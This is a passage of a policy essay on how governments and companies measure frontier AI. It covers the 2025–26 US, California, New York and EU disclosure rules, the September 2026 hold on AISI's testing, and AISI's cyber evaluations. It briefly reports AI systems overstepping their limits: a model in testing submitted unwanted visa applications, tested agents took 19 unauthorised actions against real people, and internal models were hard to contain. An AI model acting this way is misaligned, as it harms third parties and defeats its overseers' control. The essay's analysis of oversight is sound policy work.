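Other policies only resemble the paper's proposals. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes a new central team to assess and monitor AI risks across all sectors, which is closer to the broad monitoring Whittlestone and Clark wanted than AISI's focus on the most advanced models. Biden's order used compute as a signal of powerful models, as they had suggested, but by 2023 many people were recommending that. The paper probably helped make government measurement a familiar idea among the people officials consulted after ChatGPT, but the shock of ChatGPT better explains how much governments spent and how quickly they acted.

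### What developers do not know

In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bronwyn Howell (2024) criticises the assumption behind these schemes that companies can identify AI's dangers and write plans for them. She does not name Whittlestone and Clark. Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee, but Howell argues that AI has a further problem, because its developers are still finding out what their own systems can do. She borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. She finds the same assumption in the European AI Act, which by her count uses the word "risk" 767 times, and in Biden's order, which uses it 101 times and never mentions uncertainty.

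Clifford agreed with Howell about the facts, telling MPs that neither governments nor developers could say what a model would be able to do before it was built. Her criticism weakens the case for reporting more than the case for testing, because a company cannot report what it has not discovered. A government that runs its own tests can learn something new, which fits Whittlestone and Clark's definition of measurement as reducing uncertainty about a thing, no matter who is uncertain.

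Testing is also limited because testers look for the dangers they can imagine. The UK government conceded at AISI's founding that tests might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. To deal with the dangers that tests miss, Howell wants regulators who understand the businesses that use AI and can make good judgements on little evidence. That is sensible, but even people with good judgement need some evidence, so the case for giving regulators more of it still holds despite her objection.

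### Measurement or licensing

In his 2024 essay, Clark warns about the powers that governments might seek. He calls policy "a ratchet" because people rarely get back a power once they give it to a government, so today's powers are the minimum that future governments will have. He had come to doubt proposals to require a licence to develop AI or to create new agencies that could hold up a release. As an example, he cites the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he thinks discouraged the building of reactors.

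He also doubted that such controls would work for long. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later. He had learned to distrust forecasts, including his own. The misuses OpenAI predicted for GPT-2 did happen, but mostly later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. He concluded that people should push for a few policies, such as measurement, that would be useful however AI develops.

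Clark had a stake in the question, because Anthropic would have needed one of those licences. In practice, measurement and power were harder to separate than he suggests. By 2024 the measurements governments most wanted required access to unreleased models and unpublished figures. A government can request these and depend on companies' goodwill, or it can demand them, using the kind of power Clark fears. Falling training costs also make monitoring harder, because a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute.

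The American reporting duty is a counterexample to Clark's guarantee that people would be unable to take such powers back from governments. Seven months after he wrote that, a new president ended the duty on his first day in office by cancelling the executive order that imposed it. He could do this without Congress, so a licensing law might have lasted much longer.

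## 2025 and 2026: disclosure laws, interrupted testing and companies that measure themselves

On 29 September 2025, eight months after President Trump ended the federal reporting duty, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which revived parts of that duty. Because the act is a state statute, a president cannot cancel it by executive order. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

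### What companies must report

| Law | Companies covered | What they report, and to whom | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | To the public: a safety plan, and a report on each new model. To the state's Office of Emergency Services: critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from using models internally | $1 million per violation |
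| New York, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies | To the public: a safety plan. To an office in the Department of Financial Services: incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ calculations | To the Commission's AI Office: technical documents on request, notice of each model above the threshold, and serious incidents without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

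Both American laws let companies measure their own risks. A developer's safety plan must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and which results would make it act, but neither state prescribes the tests. Officials might therefore be unable to compare two companies' results for the same danger, even if both report honestly.

California requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models inside the company. Customers could not see this information themselves. But the state's definition of a critical incident is narrow, mainly covering events in which someone dies or is injured and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

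The Commission has much stronger powers. If a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, officials can evaluate the model themselves and demand access to it, including its source code. Whittlestone and Clark ruled out this privileged access in their 2021 footnote. The Commission can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The European rules also come closest to providing the early warning that Whittlestone and Clark hoped to get from monitoring compute. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a notice can arrive before training ends. But the duties generally apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

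The maximum European fine also rises with a company's turnover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California's law covers, and a smaller share for larger companies. The European maximum is 3 per cent of annual turnover for every company with a turnover above €500 million.

### What governments can only request

The American federal government relied on companies' voluntary cooperation for most of 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order did not let the government approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By early August, officials had finished a framework for testing how well models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US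 finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that companies could choose whether to take part.

At the end of September, leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to keep their models behaving as intended and external auditors to check those controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the agreement mentioned no consequences for a company that broke it.

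On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

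The task force called reporting a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary. But as Aydogan (2026) points out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. In practice, the requirement is therefore hard to distinguish from a firm request. It does cover more than California's law, under which 20 unwanted visa applications would probably not count as a critical incident.

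AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, but it has had more money and often better access than most government testers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British government had backed AISI with £360 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

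### The September 2026 hold

That access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic offered its next model of this kind, Mythos 5.1, only to some American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also cited the developers' nationality and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request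 to Bloomberg the next day, and Anthropic appeared to be complying.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept publishing during the hold. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reported tests that AISI had run on that OpenAI model before the model's release.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

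Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the actual interruption was probably longer. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts the September hold as the second time in a month that the company declined to submit a model.

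The US government intervened in September. Until then, people concerned about AISI's voluntary agreements had mostly worried that a company might change its mind. AISI had no agreement it could enforce against OpenAI, Anthropic or the White House, so it depends on the goodwill of all three.

A British law requiring companies to share their models would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government told an American company not to share its model, the company would have to stay out of the British market to obey both governments, and AISI still couldn't test the model.

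Customer access, which Whittlestone and Clark recommended, is less exposed to this kind of pressure. Once Opus 5.5 was on general sale, AISI could test it like any other customer, though with the model's safeguards on. But AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 this way, because no British organisation could buy it. Whittlestone and Clark had assumed that important AI systems would be for sale to anyone, including a foreign government. By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

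Interruptions are particularly damaging to monitoring. If AISI misses a model, its series of test results has a gap when officials most need to know whether something has changed. AISI can fill the gap later by testing the model if it goes on sale, but by then the public can use it too.

### What AISI found in December

AISI soon used its restored access to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. From 10 to 13 November it ran the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

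Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

This comes close to monitoring as Whittlestone and Clark defined it. AISI ran the same test on successive models and could tell ministers how quickly the danger was growing. The first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation, of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, had done so only in April. The December figures measure what the model can do without its cyber safeguards, which OpenAI switched off for AISI. An ordinary customer could not have got the same results.

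The result also shows how quickly such a test can become too easy. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Now that two models have succeeded every time, AISI needs a harder network to find the limits of their abilities, though it can still use this one to compare their speed and cost.

AISI's testing has also created danger. In July 2026, agents that it tested with open internet access took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI's *Incident Report* identifies no resulting harm.

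### Anthropic measures itself

Governments cannot learn some of what they would like to know by testing a finished model. Officials cannot learn from Zero Energy how much of the work of building the next model is already done by AI, or whether people at the company check that work, because only the company has those records.

Clark now publishes some of them from inside a company, though in 2021 he wanted governments to gather such information from outside. When Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, it put him in charge as Head of Public Benefit and brought three of its research teams together under him. The institute aims to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its most advanced systems. One of its founding questions is who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and how to govern such systems.

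Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses public benchmarks and previously unreported company data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. It warns that systems able to design their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In September 2026 the institute published measures of AI's share of the company's AI research, the oversight of its AI agents, and the allocation of its compute.

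All three would be useful to a government. If AI's share of the research is rising quickly, new models may arrive faster than past trends suggest, and officials will have less time to prepare. Measures of oversight could show whether people are still checking the work as agents do more of it. The division of compute shows a company's priorities, regardless of what it says publicly about safety.

Anthropic argues that it should do this work itself because the work requires close contact with the most advanced systems. It made that argument about safety research and now extends it to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. The company can observe how its own engineers' jobs change before similar changes reach other employers. A government could demand the same data, but it would first have to know that the data existed and what to ask for. Voluntary publication can give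 legislators a working example to copy into law.

Part of the case against companies measuring themselves comes from Clark's own paper, which warned that private organisations would measure AI in ways that suited narrow commercial interests. Anthropic decides what to measure, how to define it and when to publish. It can also stop publishing, as OpenAI did with many of GPT-4's technical details. A figure showing that AI does much of Anthropic's research is both a warning to regulators and an advertisement to customers and investors. And one company's figures are comparable with its rivals' only if they all count the same things in the same way.

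Outside auditors could deal with some of these problems. If they had access to internal records, they could catch a false figure or a control that does not work. On 3 December 2026 the companies that had signed the White House agreement accepted an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

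However, companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot noted when the companies signed. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, and officials learn little if they never see the reports. The auditors are also asked only to check safety controls, not to decide whether a company is measuring the right things, which was what worried Whittlestone and Clark.

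Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a better arrangement for Britain, in which AISI would help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. Companies might still pay for the evaluations, but a public body would decide what counted as competent. AISI already has some influence of this kind, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect.

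### Scoring the predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Governments have adopted part of it, so outcomes can't clearly confirm or refute the predictions. A prediction may have come true because governments did too little, or failed because their monitoring worked.

Whittlestone and Clark were partly right to predict that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful AI and that governments would lack the tools to respond. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in any test. The American government's new tools were weak because the testing framework it finished in August was voluntary and the reporting order it issued in October carried no penalties.

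But several of the best-known incidents happened while developers were testing models, and the prediction was about products that companies had chosen to deploy. There is little sign that the companies went ahead because nobody was measuring. Carelessness and surprise explain the incidents better, and AISI, which had every reason to be careful, had an accident of the same kind.

The best-supported prediction is that companies' knowledge would get further ahead of governments'. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their strongest models could be safely released. A government that tested every model on sale would have seen most of what mattered in 2021, but in 2026 it would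 miss the models that most worry the companies building them.

The gap has not widened everywhere. By late 2026 the British government was testing unreleased models for abilities that alarmed the country's cybersecurity agency. The government knows far more than it did in 2021 about the models that companies choose to share.

Whittlestone and Clark also thought the widening gap would lead to surprises and then to hasty laws. There have been surprises, and the White House has taken two hasty measures, though neither was a law. It reversed its hold on British testing within weeks and announced a duty to report incidents one day after Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department.

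The statutes fit the prediction less well. Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice and signed the narrower law a year later. The European Union spent more than three years on its AI Act, although legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late in the process, after ChatGPT surprised them.

Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about who would fill the gap is half right so far. Private money pays for much of the measuring, including at an institute that one of the paper's authors runs, and the White House agreement will add auditors whom the companies hire. But a government built and funds AISI, so the private sector has not taken over the field.

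There is little evidence yet that the private measures are biased towards commercial interests. Anthropic has published figures that could encourage governments to regulate it, which a company that cared only about avoiding rules would not do. A better test will be whether Anthropic keeps publishing a measure once it starts to make the company look bad.
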